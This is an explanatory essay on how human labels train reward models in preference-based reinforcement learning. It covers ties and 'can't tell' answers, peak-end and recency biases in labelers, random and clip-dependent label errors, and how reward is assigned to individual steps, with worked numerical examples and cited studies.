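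How much this matters depends on what researchers do with the reward. The shrinkage never reverses a preference, but it reduces small differences proportionally more than large ones. With θ at 5, a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.58 and a difference of 3 shrinks to 2.15. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a fixed spread before training the policy, which would cancel uniform shrinkage but not this unevenness.

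The formula also can't hold for every pair at once. Suppose A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 1.5. With θ at 5, the formula shrinks each of those differences to 0.92, which would put A ahead of C by 1.84. But applied directly to A and C, it shrinks their difference of 3 to 2.15. No single set of returns can match all three results, so a real reward model could only fit them approximately.

Liu and colleagues first tested their argument on artificial labels generated from Rao and Kupper's model. A reward model that assumed the same formula recovered the true differences better than a Bradley–Terry model did, and the improvement grew with the number of ties. The test favoured that reward model, however, because the labels followed its formula by design.

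Next they adjusted the training to undo the predicted shrinkage, using a dataset in which people chose between chatbot answers and could not declare a tie. With θ set to 5, a small language model's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. They also applied the adjustment to a larger model and had two other language models compare its answers with those of a normally trained model. The two judges chose the adjusted model's answers in 55.8% and 53.7% of the cases where they picked a winner.

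Ties may not explain this improvement. The team had the two judges mark which of the dataset's more than 160,000 pairs were equally good. One marked 847 (about 0.5%) and the other 3,553 (about 2.2%). But with θ at 5, two equally good answers should tie 67% of the time, and answers that differ by 3 should still tie 19% of the time. Such a high θ doesn't fit so few ties, so the adjustment may have helped for some other reason, such as changing how strongly the training responds to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

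When Liu and colleagues trained chatbots only on the pairs marked as ties, treating each pair as a tie gave clearly better chatbots than treating one answer as the winner. But language models had both marked the ties and judged the results. The team describes the lack of ties labeled by people as the study's main limitation, and none of its experiments involved clips of behaviour.

### What the discarded pairs leave out

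Leaving out can't-tell pairs, as Metcalf and colleagues also did, seems safer than treating them as ties, because it assumes nothing about which clip is better. But the pairs that confuse people are not a random sample, so leaving them out could bias the remaining data.

Discarding "can't tell" answers can leave the reward model without direct evidence about how some outcomes compare. For their pendulum task, Christiano and colleagues told labelers that a visible pendulum that hasn't fallen is better than one off the screen. Labelers can therefore compare an upright pendulum with a fallen or invisible one. But if they compare a fallen pendulum with an invisible one, or two invisible ones, they will probably answer "can't tell", and the program will discard the pair. The remaining comparisons indicate that being upright is best, but not whether leaving the screen is better or worse than falling.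 The reward for leaving the screen then depends on how the network generalizes.

Discarding "can't tell" answers can reverse a preference. Suppose people compare a careful grasp with a fast one in 100 pairs of clips. The fast grasp works in 40 pairs, and people prefer it. In the other 60 it knocks the object away, and people would prefer the careful grasp if they could see this. But in 30 of those 60 pairs the object lands outside the camera's view, and people answer "can't tell". Discarding those 30 answers leaves the fast grasp preferred 40 to 30, although people would prefer the careful grasp 60 to 40 if they could see every outcome.

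| What happens to the 30 confusing pairs | Votes for fast | Votes for careful | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second camera shows the object | 40 | 60 | Careful leads by 0.41 |
| The program discards them | 40 | 30 | Fast leads by 0.29 |
| The program counts them as ties | 55 | 45 | Fast leads by 0.20 |

With either coding, the reward model gives a higher reward to the grasp that usually fails. More labels from the same camera would only increase its confidence in that ranking. Forcing people to guess wouldn't help either, because random guesses would also add about 15 votes to each side.

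This example assumes that the reward model gives every fast grasp the same reward. A model that takes the object's position as an input might learn from the 30 visible failures that knocking the object away is bad, and apply this to the hidden ones. In general, discarding pairs that confuse people does little harm if, given everything the reward model can observe, the confusion is unrelated to which clip is better. Discarding them causes bias when bad behaviour is also harder to see. Confusion can depend on quality in other ways too. For example, Lee and colleagues simulate a labeler that skips pairs in which both clips score badly.

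Christiano and colleagues tried to reduce confusion by having labelers play each Atari game for five minutes before labeling it, and asked them to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. This saves data, but it may turn some honest "can't tell" answers into guesses. Even so, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, and the researchers suggest that its short clips may have been too confusing to judge.

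### Similar, incomparable and unintelligible pairs

People may decline to pick a winner for reasons that neither answer fully captures. Suppose a robot carries a glass of water across a kitchen:

| Kind of pair | Example | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Both robots take about 10 seconds and spill nothing | Record a tie |
| Incomparable | One robot is slow and spills nothing, the other is quick and spills a little | Ask about speed and spilling separately, or set a rule for weighing them |
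| Unintelligible | A cupboard door hides one of the glasses | Show a better view or a longer clip |

Christiano and colleagues' instructions are clear about the first and third kinds, but a labeler with an incomparable pair could reasonably answer "can't tell", because the pair is hard to evaluate, or "tie", because neither clip seems better. For some tasks, such as Hopper, the researchers avoided this ambiguity by telling labelers which criterion took priority.

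We can test whether a tie means equality by improving one clip slightly. Call the slow run A and the quick run B, and let A′ be a run that is one second faster than A and still spills nothing. If A and B were exactly equal, people should prefer A′ to B. If they still can't choose, they may find speed and spilling hard to weigh against each other, or they may just not notice a one-second difference. In the second case, they should also call A and A′ equal.

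Half-half labels can't represent the case where people prefer A′ to A but can't choose between B and either of them. The labels imply that all three have the same return, which contradicts the preference for A′. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts B's return midway between the other two and predicts that 68% of people will choose A′ over B and 68% will choose B over A, although nobody expressed either preference.

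Kovuru and Jannu separate the answers further. Their judges watch two AI agents attempt the same computer task and can choose one, call it a tie, call both unacceptable or abstain. Because "both unacceptable" expresses no preference, the rating formula treats it as a tie, but the system keeps it as a separate label. The same distinction would be useful in training an agent. A half-half label for two failed runs pulls their returns together, but the reward model can only learn that both are bad from comparisons with better runs.

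Judges who abstain give a reason. The pair goes back into the queue for someone else, and the abstention doesn't affect the ratings. Kovuru and Jannu plan to publish the abstention rate for each reason, because a high rate for one kind of task is information about the task. Researchers collecting labels for reward models could use the same approach. If the reason for most can't-tell answers was "the object is out of view", they would know to move the camera before collecting more labels.

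When several people judge the same pair, Kovuru and Jannu count an agent as the winner only if it gets more than half of all votes, including ties and "both unacceptable" votes. If two of five judges choose A, one chooses B and two call a tie, the result is a tie. This rule prevents a minority from deciding the outcome, but it discards the fact that A got twice as many votes as B. Counting each tie as half a vote for each agent would give A 60% of the vote.

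### How often do people call a tie?

Few published studies report how often people call a tie when comparing robots or computer-using agents. Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons of robot policies, but required evaluators to choose a winner. They note that a task that is very easy or very hard for both policies can hide the difference between them, so some of those choices may have been nearly random. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which compares policies in simulated copies of real scenes, lets people answer that two policies are tied. It also asks them to explain each answer in writing, which its researchers found made the answers more accurate. Kovuru and Jannu's main example has 29 ties in 211 votes, but they invented those numbers to illustrate their method.

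Reported rates of ties and "not sure" answers vary widely. Ding and colleagues' labelers were told to choose only if they saw a clear difference, and they answered "Not Sure" more than half the time. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined chatbot votes and reports a median tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched pairs of chatbots. Ties became less common as the gap between chatbots grew (a correlation of −0.575), as both tie models predict. A rate measured on one kind of comparison can't be applied to another, because it depends on how similar the options are and how the question defines a tie.

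Automatic measures can produce far more ties than these. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compared runs of AI agents on tasks that included text games, office work and programming. Judging runs only by whether they succeeded made 74.9% of comparisons ties, because both agents had succeeded or both had failed. Counting partial progress reduced the figure to 49.7%, and including how quickly each agent made that progress reduced it to about 35%. No people judged these runs, so the figures don't show how often a person would call a tie.

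Many of the tied runs did differ in quality. Diaz also tested the measures on simple simulated tasks, with agents he had made by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a perfect policy, so he knew their correct order. Success alone ordered only 12.8% of the pairs correctly, while the measures that accounted for both progress and speed ordered at least 94% correctly. An oracle labeler that used success as its task score would therefore give half-half labels to about three quarters of pairs like those in the main study, including many in which a person watching both runs could have picked the better one.

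## Do striking or late events in a clip count for too much?

A clip's return counts every step equally. If a robot arm bumps a table, the return falls by the same amount whether the bump comes in the first second or the last. People may weigh an early bump and a late one differently. According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one. A related finding, duration neglect, is that an experience's length has little effect on how people judge it. If labelers judge clips this way, their answers will contain a systematic bias that more labels can't remove.

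### Where the peak-end rule comes from

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about 1 °C. Most of them still found the extra 30 seconds unpleasant, so the long trial involved more discomfort overall. But when asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

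On average, the students judged correctly which trial was longer, so they had not simply lost track of time. Their choices depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly.

Labelers watch an agent's behaviour rather than experience it, so studies of observers are more relevant to them. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read sequences of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes. These readers judged the sequence 2, 5, 8, 4 less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8.

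| Series of ratings | Sum | Average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

If people had added up the discomfort, they would have judged the longer series to be worse. But the ordinary average predicts their judgment as well as the peak-end rule does. The cold-water result is ambiguous in the same way, because adding a milder half minute also lowers the average. Both results are strong evidence against adding and weaker evidence that the peak and the end are special. Across all the series in the earlier experiment, the peak and the final rating together explained 94% of the variation in people's judgments, which is better evidence for the peak-end rule.

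In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed students short films without a plot, such as penguins diving off a glacier. Each film had a short version and one about three times as long. The pleasant films averaged 37 seconds in the short version and 110 seconds in the long one, but students rated their overall pleasure at 50 out of 100 for the short versions and 53 for the long ones, a difference that was not significant.

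If labelers ignore the length of a whole clip, it does little harm in reward modeling, because researchers usually compare clips of equal length, for which total and average reward give the same ranking. It is a bigger problem if labelers ignore how long an event lasts within a clip. They might judge two clips equally bad even though a robot drags a cup along the table for one second in the first and for four seconds in the second, which should be penalized more.

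### How strong is the effect of a better ending?

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested how the end of a procedure affects patients' memory of it, in a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument at rest for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the end of the procedure less painful. These patients rated their pain in the last three minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others. Afterwards they rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others.

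A better ending improved how patients remembered the experience, but only by half a point. The trial also gives reason to doubt that the end carries special weight. Patients' overall ratings correlated most strongly with their average pain (0.56), followed by their peak pain (0.44). The correlation with pain in the last three minutes (0.33) was almost the same as with pain in the first three (0.32). About nine in ten patients had received sedatives or painkillers, which may have affected what they remembered.

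*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 results, found a similar pattern. Overall judgments of an experience had a correlation of 0.58 with its peak and end. Duration had almost no effect, and the beginning mattered less than the peak and end. But the average of all moments predicted people's judgments about as well as the peak and end. An experience with a bad peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too, so a high correlation doesn't show that people ignore the other moments. Psychologists still dispute whether endings count for more simply because they are endings.

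Early events can also dominate. *First impressions or good endings?* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) reports nine studies with 569 people, who opened boxes containing a series of objects of different values. All the boxes were worth the same in total, but in some the valuable objects were clustered at the beginning, middle or end. Soon afterwards, people strongly preferred the boxes that started well. After a night's delay, they liked all the boxes with clusters equally. Labelers answer within seconds, so if clips were like these boxes, we would expect early events to count for too much.

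### Viewers of flawed television pictures

Research on television picture quality is closer to labeling, because viewers watch a short video and judge what they saw. Digital compression produces flaws that come and go, and engineers wanted to know how much each one affects a viewer's overall rating.

In *Measurement of scene-dependent quality variations in digitally coded television pictures*, Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995) put identical flaws in the first or last 10 seconds of a 30-second video. Ratings were typically about half a point lower on a five-point scale when the flaws came last. In *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*, Hands and Avons (2001) also found lower ratings when the worst pictures came at the end of a 30-second video. The severity of the worst flaw predicted ratings best, and how long a flaw lasted made little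 difference. This kind of duration neglect, in which people give little weight to how long an event within a clip lasts, could distort a reward model.

The effect of late flaws disappeared when Hands and Avons asked viewers to rate the picture continuously. Continuous rating made no such difference in the cold-water experiments. The 32 students reported their discomfort throughout, but when Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without those reports, 24 of 37 people still chose the long trial. Viewers may overweight late flaws partly because they forget the early ones, but the preference for the long trial doesn't depend on forgetting how cold the water was.

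Hamberg and de Ridder (1999), in *Time-varying Image Quality*, measured how quickly the influence of earlier moments fades. Viewers continuously rated a three-minute video and gave overall ratings to segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. In the formula that best fitted the ratings, a moment *s* seconds before the end has a weight of exp(−*s*/26), so a moment 26 seconds before the end counts about 37% as much as the last one.

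The formula also cubes the severity of flaws. Suppose one 10-second video has a flaw of severity 4 for one second and another has a flaw of severity 1 throughout. The first video has a lower average severity (0.4 against 1). But if each second's severity is cubed before averaging, the first scores 6.4 and the second scores 1, so viewers should consider the first one worse.

Giving a severe event a lot of weight can be reasonable. If a robot briefly hits someone, most people would want that to outweigh several seconds of smooth movement, and a reward model can represent this with a large penalty for hitting people. The weighting becomes a problem when an event's effect depends on what else is in the clip. Under a strict peak rule, a second collision as bad as the first makes a clip no worse, whereas a return counts both. Comparing a clip with one collision to a similar clip with two would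 test whether labelers follow this rule.

### The recency-weighted return

Researchers can simulate a labeler who pays more attention to the end of a clip by changing how the rewards are added up:

recency-weighted return = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

Here H is the number of steps in the clip, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The last step has a weight of 1, the step before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. When γ is 1, this is the ordinary return. When γ is less than 1, earlier rewards count for less, whereas a discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

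Lee and colleagues use this formula with γ = 0.9 for a simulated labeler they call "Myopic", to see how such labels affect training. They chose it because people may remember the end of a clip better, but they did not estimate γ from human answers. With γ = 0.9 and clips of 50 steps, the last ten steps get about 65% of the total weight.

Suppose two clips each have 50 steps. Clip A earns 1 point on each of its first 25 steps, clip B earns 1 point on each of its last ten, and neither earns anything on its other steps. The last column uses Hamberg and de Ridder's 26-second curve and assumes that each clip lasts two seconds.

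| Clip | Ordinary return | Recency-weighted return, γ = 0.9 | Weighted return, television curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewards in the first half | 25 | 0.7 | 23.6 |
| B: rewards in the last fifth | 10 | 6.5 | 9.9 |

A labeler with γ = 0.9 chooses B, although A has two and a half times the return. B wins only if γ is below about 0.97. The television curve corresponds to a γ of about 0.998 per step in this example, so A wins easily.

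The curve predicts much more recency weighting in longer clips:

| Length of clip | Share of the weight on the last fifth |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 21% |
| 10 seconds | 23% |
| 30 seconds | 30% |
| 3 minutes | 75% |

If every part of a clip counted equally, the last fifth would get 20% of the weight. A clip would have to last about two and a quarter minutes for its last fifth to get the 65% that Lee and colleagues assumed. If recency affects judgements of behaviour as it does judgements of picture quality, it should barely matter for the one- to two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used. It could be a serious drawback of comparing whole trajectories, although doing so avoids the problem of what happens after a clip ends.

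The comparison is only a rough guide, because Hamberg and de Ridder's viewers rated picture quality and watched segments of at least 10 seconds. People might also give more weight to the end of a two-second clip for reasons other than memory, such as needing the first half second to work out what they are looking at.

### What have researchers measured with agents?

*Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021) tested the peak-end rule with videos of robots. People watched a video with either a positive or a negative peak and end, then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to one of the robots. Those who saw the positive version offered 512 yen on average, compared with 409 yen for the negative version (p = 0.039).

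The difference is about a third of a standard deviation. The experiment is weak evidence about labeling, because the gift measured people's generosity toward a robot rather than their judgment of how well it had done a task. The peak and the end also changed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

Other work with robots assumes the peak-end rule instead of testing it. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), a robot learns from the moments when a person steps in to correct it. One version of the method assumes that the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour peaked and then fell until they intervened. It alternates between estimating when the peak occurred and refitting its estimate of how good each moment was. The paper cites the peak-end rule as its motivation, but a person who steps in because a robot is about to drop something is reacting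 to a current problem, not summing up a finished clip.

*Preference Transformer* replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum, Σ w_t r_t, in which the network learns both the weight w_t and the reward r_t of each step from labels. If a model like this predicts new human choices better than an otherwise similar model with equal weights, the equal-weight model's sum of rewards is probably a poor description of how people judge clips.

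Large weights near the end of clips would not prove that people overweight late events. The prediction depends only on the product of weight and reward, so a reward of 2 with a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with a weight of 1. The weights may also reflect what happens in a clip rather than when it happens. In clips of a robot picking something up, the grasp usually comes late and often decides which clip is better. A network could therefore put a large weight on late steps even if people would care just as much about an early grasp.

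To measure the effect of timing, researchers would need to weight each step only by its position in the clip and include the same events early in some clips and late in others. They could then fit a single value of γ to human answers and check whether it predicts new answers better than γ = 1.

### Clip length and display

Very short clips leave little time for early events to fade from memory, but they are harder to judge. *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment* (2016) compared ratings of compressed videos lasting from 1.5 to 10 seconds. Accuracy rose steadily up to 7 seconds and was significantly worse at 1.5 seconds than at 5 or more. The paper recommends 5 seconds because viewers can rate more videos when each is shorter. On the television curve, the first moment of a 5-second clip counts 83% as much as the last, so lengthening clips from 2 to 5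 seconds should add little recency weighting. It may make judgments of behaviour more accurate only on some tasks, since a fall is easier to spot than a slight limp.

Pinson and Wolf, in *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies*, found an even shorter memory than Hamberg and de Ridder did. Their viewers moved a slider to rate a video as it played, and what they had seen more than about 15 seconds earlier didn't seem to affect their ratings. However, the instructions encouraged them to respond to rapid changes, so they may have remembered earlier flaws and deliberately ignored them. The result may therefore not apply to people who are asked to judge a whole trajectory.

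When labelers watch two clips one after the other, the second is fresher in memory, and the first may set the standard for judging it. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, showed both clips side by side, which they argue should prevent such order effects. They also looped the clips with no time limit, so that people could review every part many times. They expected looping to reduce the peak-end effect only partially, and did not test how well either measure worked.

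Their argument about order is sound, but side-by-side videos make viewers shift their attention between the two pictures, as Pinson and Wolf point out. A labeler watching one robot may therefore miss a brief stumble by the other. If the videos loop, the labeler has another chance to see it, provided they keep watching.

If clips play one after the other, researchers can shuffle which comes first, so that a tendency to favour the second clip adds only random error. Shuffling doesn't correct recency weighting within a clip, because a late stumble is still late whichever clip plays first.

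The order of clips across a whole session can matter too. In Pinson and Wolf's experiment, several viewers gave a perfect score to a video from a VHS tape when they saw it near the start, before they had seen any studio-quality pictures in the test itself. Viewers who saw the same video later gave it scores closer to those from an earlier test. Comparing two clips directly should reduce this problem.

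### Late events or future prospects?

People may care about the end of a clip because it affects what happens next. Bewley and Lecue consider this a more fundamental problem than the peak-end rule, because people often judge what an agent is about to do or nearly did. When Knox and colleagues fitted the regret model to people's choices in the delivery game, the end of a clip counted for a lot. This could be because people were considering what would happen next or because of recency weighting, but only recency weighting is a mistake.

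Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an older experiment that suggests a way to separate the two. People talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Some believed they would not meet again, and others expected to continue on another day. How people felt during the last conversation was closely related to their opinion of the whole relationship, but only among those who believed the relationship was over. If the last conversation had mattered because of what it suggested about future meetings, it should have mattered more to those who expected to meet again. Researchers could likewise vary what labelers believe will happen after a clip.

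The following comparisons would separate recency weighting from judgments about the future:

| Pair of clips | If late events weigh more | If people judge what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm makes the same bump early or late, and both clips end in the same position | Prefer the early bump | No preference |
| A van makes three ordinary moves toward its destination or three away from it, and the game continues | No preference | Prefer the moves toward it |
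| The same two van clips, but labelers know that the game stops when the clip ends | No preference | No preference |

In the first pair, the bump must have no lasting effect, and labelers should know that the robot will stop and reset after the clip. Otherwise they might reasonably expect an arm that has just bumped something to do it again. In the van clips, every move carries the same penalty, so recency weighting can't favour either direction. If people still prefer the van that drives toward its destination when the game is about to stop, they may be rewarding what the van seemed to be trying to do.

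The first pair could also show how large the effect is. Suppose the clips last five seconds and have 50 steps, with the two bumps four seconds apart. First, the researchers compare the late bump with a clip that has no bump. If 88% of people prefer the clean clip, the Bradley–Terry model puts the cost of a late bump at about 2. The share of people who prefer the early bump to the late one then depends on how much weight the early bump has lost:

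| Assumption about labelers | Weight of the early bump | Predicted preference for the early bump |
|---|---|---|
| All steps count equally | 1 | 50% |
| Influence fades as in the television study | 0.86 | 57% |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.01 | 88% |

A few dozen people would be enough to tell γ = 0.9 from equal weighting. About 400 people, each judging one pair, would give an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect.

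## How does a wrong label become a wrong reward?

The harm that wrong labels do to a reward model depends on whether they are spread evenly over all clips or concentrated in certain kinds.

### Random flips

Suppose each answer has the same chance, ε, of coming out reversed, whatever the clips show. If a share P of people would choose clip A without such slips, the share of labels that favour A is

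P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

When ε is 10%, a trajectory that is truly preferred 99% of the time gets 89.2% of the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% preference corresponds to a difference in return of 4.6, and an 89.2% preference to a difference of 2.1, so the fitted difference is less than half the true one.

| True lead of clip A | True preference for A | Labels for A with 10% flips | Fitted lead |
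|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 89% | 2.11 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90% | 2.20 |

As long as ε is below 50%, most labels on each pair favour the better clip, and a larger true lead still gives a larger fitted lead. But small leads shrink by about a fifth, and no fitted lead can exceed 2.2. If a collision is ten times as bad as a delay with a penalty of 1, the fitted reward makes it look less than three times as bad.

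Other kinds of randomness preserve the proportions between differences in return. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, doubling a simulated labeler's randomness halves every difference in return, so 90% accuracy on a pair drops to 75%. Rescaling the rewards would undo this, but not the uneven effect of flipping labels at a constant rate.

This uneven compression can change the order of clips that people never compare directly. Suppose clips A, B, C and D have true returns of 4, 3.5, 2 and 0, and people compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the fitted lead of A over D is 2.05. B leads C by 1.12 and C leads D by 1.42, which puts B 2.54 above D. The reward model therefore ranks B above A. Enough direct comparisons of A and B would correct this.

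Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that the order stays correct if most labels on every pair are right and every pair has some chance of appearing. However, the proof relies on a result about classifiers that can fit each pair separately. A reward model can't do this, because the difference in reward between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. By contrast, *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) concludes that, with the logistic loss used here, label noise can change which of two candidate models has the lower loss.

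Random flips also make each label less informative. For closely matched clips, the number of labels needed to find the better one is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. Compared with no flips, that is about 1.6 times as many labels at 10% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was better. With the usual logistic loss, the models picked the larger digit in 89.8% of new pairs with no flips, 80.8% with 10% flips and 58.3% with 40% flips. Random error does less harm with far more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions, and still found the learning trend its theory predicts, though the theory requires more comparisons when labels are noisy.

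### Correcting for slips

If researchers know the error rate, they can include it in the formula. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, followed Christiano and colleagues in assuming that labelers answer at random 10% of the time. They replaced the predicted preference P in the loss with

P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

The 0.05 comes from the half of the random answers that favour A. The other half favour B, so 10% random answers have the same effect as flipping 5% of the labels, and setting ε to 5% in the earlier formula gives the same equation. Because the equation accounts for slips separately from the reward difference, the reward model recovers the full difference of 4.6 when the error rate is right.

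The correction also reduces the influence of surprising labels. When the model gives A a lead of 5, a label for B pushes that lead down with a slope of 0.99 without the correction and only 0.11 with it, because the correction treats the label as a probable slip. At a lead of 1, the slope falls only from 0.73 to 0.61. This helps when the model is right about the clear pairs. If it is confidently wrong, correct labels that contradict it lose influence too.

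The correction also depends on the error rate it assumes. If 10% of labels are flipped and the formula allows for 5%, a true difference of 4.6 is estimated as 2.7. If no labels are flipped, 99% of them may favour A, but the formula can't give a probability above 95%. The fitted difference will then grow until something else in the training stops it. Ibarz and colleagues report that their human labelers made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time, up to twice the rate the correction assumes.

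Estimating the rate from the labels themselves has a limit. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a model in which each labeler has their own probability, q, of giving the answer that fits the reward:

P′ = qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ)

Reversing the sign of every reward and replacing every q with 1 − q gives exactly the same predictions. Labelers who are right 90% of the time about one reward look the same as labelers who are wrong 90% of the time about its opposite. Researchers need outside information, such as a few pairs with known answers, to tell the two groups apart.

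### Errors that depend on the clips

Labelers make more mistakes on some clips than on others. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup with a gentle grip or a firm one, and the gentle grip is better. The robot's fingers partly hide the cup during a gentle grip, so labelers make more mistakes when comparing a gentle grip with a dropped cup than when comparing a firm grip with a dropped cup.

| Pair | True lead | Flipped labels | Labels for the grip | Fitted lead |
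|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle grip or drop | 3 | 20% | 77% | 1.22 |
| Firm grip or drop | 2 | 5% | 84% | 1.68 |

Most labels on both pairs are right, but the reward model ranks the firm grip above the gentle one. More labels on the same two pairs would reinforce this ranking. Having people compare the two grips directly would help, unless they misjudge that pair more than half the time.

Nishimori and colleagues assume that the error rate is the same for every pair, though they acknowledge that real errors are more common when the two options are similar. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) still describes learning from errors that vary between pairs as an open problem.

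Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several such errors on six simulated tasks. Three involved walking or running, and three involved a robot arm. A program chose the clip with the higher return, and the researchers then reversed 10% to 40% of its labels according to different rules:

- Uniform noise reverses labels at random.
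- Similarity noise mostly affects pairs of clips that look alike, as measured either from the raw data or from a compressed version that a neural network produced.
- Magnitude noise depends on how much the two clips differ in a feature such as the force of the robot's motors.
- Margin noise affects pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal returns.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with one of the other two rules.

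They mainly tested RIME, a method designed for wrong labels. It finds labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions, then removes or reverses them. They judged it by the task scores of agents trained on the rewards. The table shows average scores with 30% of labels reversed, and its last column is for margin noise combined with similarity in the raw data.

| Task | Uniform | Similarity (raw data) | Magnitude | Margin | Hybrid |
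|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 363 | 517 | 625 | 498 | 369 |
| Cheetah running | 473 | 381 | 440 | 182 | 295 |
| Four-legged walking | 313 | 214 | 216 | 195 | 156 |
| Button pressing | 2,782 | 1,306 | 3,477 | 865 | 1,124 |

With 10% of labels reversed, noise that depended on the clips gave lower scores than uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons on the walking and running tasks, and in all 15 on the robot-arm tasks. Each score averages only five runs, which often varied widely, so small differences between scores are weak evidence.

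RIME probably struggles because the reward model can learn errors that follow a pattern. Wrong labels then agree with the model's predictions and look trustworthy. Errors on near-ties are also hard to spot, since the model has no strong prediction for them to contradict. Three methods with no special protection against wrong labels often did better than RIME. At least one of them beat it in 94% of the settings for the running cheetah, 63% for two-legged walking and 56% for four-legged walking. SURF, one of the three, often did worst. It uses the reward model to label extra pairs, which may multiply the model's mistakes.

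These results may exaggerate the danger. People don't know which pairs the reward model is unsure about, so margin noise is partly artificial. Li and colleagues also tried different mixtures for one kind of hybrid noise and reported the most harmful mixture for each setting.

Errors that depend on the clips can do less harm than random ones. When a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart, it was wrong 45.8% of the time, but mostly when the two poles leaned at similar angles. The agent trained on its labels scored −201, while an agent trained on labels with uniform errors at the same rate scored −2,237. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how good the reward will be.

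### When most labelers make the same mistake

More labels reinforce a mistake that most labelers make, as with OpenAI's grasping robot. Suppose each labeler has a 40% chance of choosing the better of two clips. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for the fitted lead of the better clip runs from about −0.8 to just below 0. With 10,000 labels, it narrows to between −0.45 and −0.37, so the estimate is much more precise but still has the wrong sign.

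Majority voting makes things worse:

| Labelers per pair | Chance that the majority is right | Fitted lead if majority votes become the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 35% | −0.6 |
| 11 | 25% | −1.1 |
| 51 | 7% | −2.5 |

If each labeler is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, but if a shared bias makes each labeler wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 75% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random error but strengthens a shared bias, and it makes the mistaken preference look stronger than any individual's answers suggest.

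The table assumes that labelers make mistakes independently. If a bad camera angle misleads everyone on the same pairs, even three labelers may agree on the wrong label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that when people who label text for language models share working conditions, their answers may shift in the same direction, and the reward model is likely to learn this shift as a preference. The paper cites evidence from other kinds of machine learning that a larger dataset doesn't reliably prevent such biases from growing.

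### Which step earned the label?

Even a correct label can put reward in the wrong place, because it covers a whole clip and doesn't show which step mattered.

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, which takes one step. In every successful clip so far, the arm also made a wide, fast swing that lasted five steps and had no effect on the cup. People prefer these clips to clips with neither event 95% of the time, so the two events together must earn about 3. The model could divide this amount in any of these ways:

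| How the model divides the reward | Placing the cup | The whole swing | Predicted preference for placing without a swing over a swing without placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to placing | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Equally between the two events | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Equally across the six steps | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12% |

All three models fit the labels equally well. Ibarz and colleagues' training favours the last one because it penalizes the square of each predicted reward to keep rewards small. For a fixed total reward, this penalty is lowest when every step gets the same amount. Other parts of the training and the structure of the network also affect how the reward is divided among steps, but a long event can receive reward simply because it takes up more steps.

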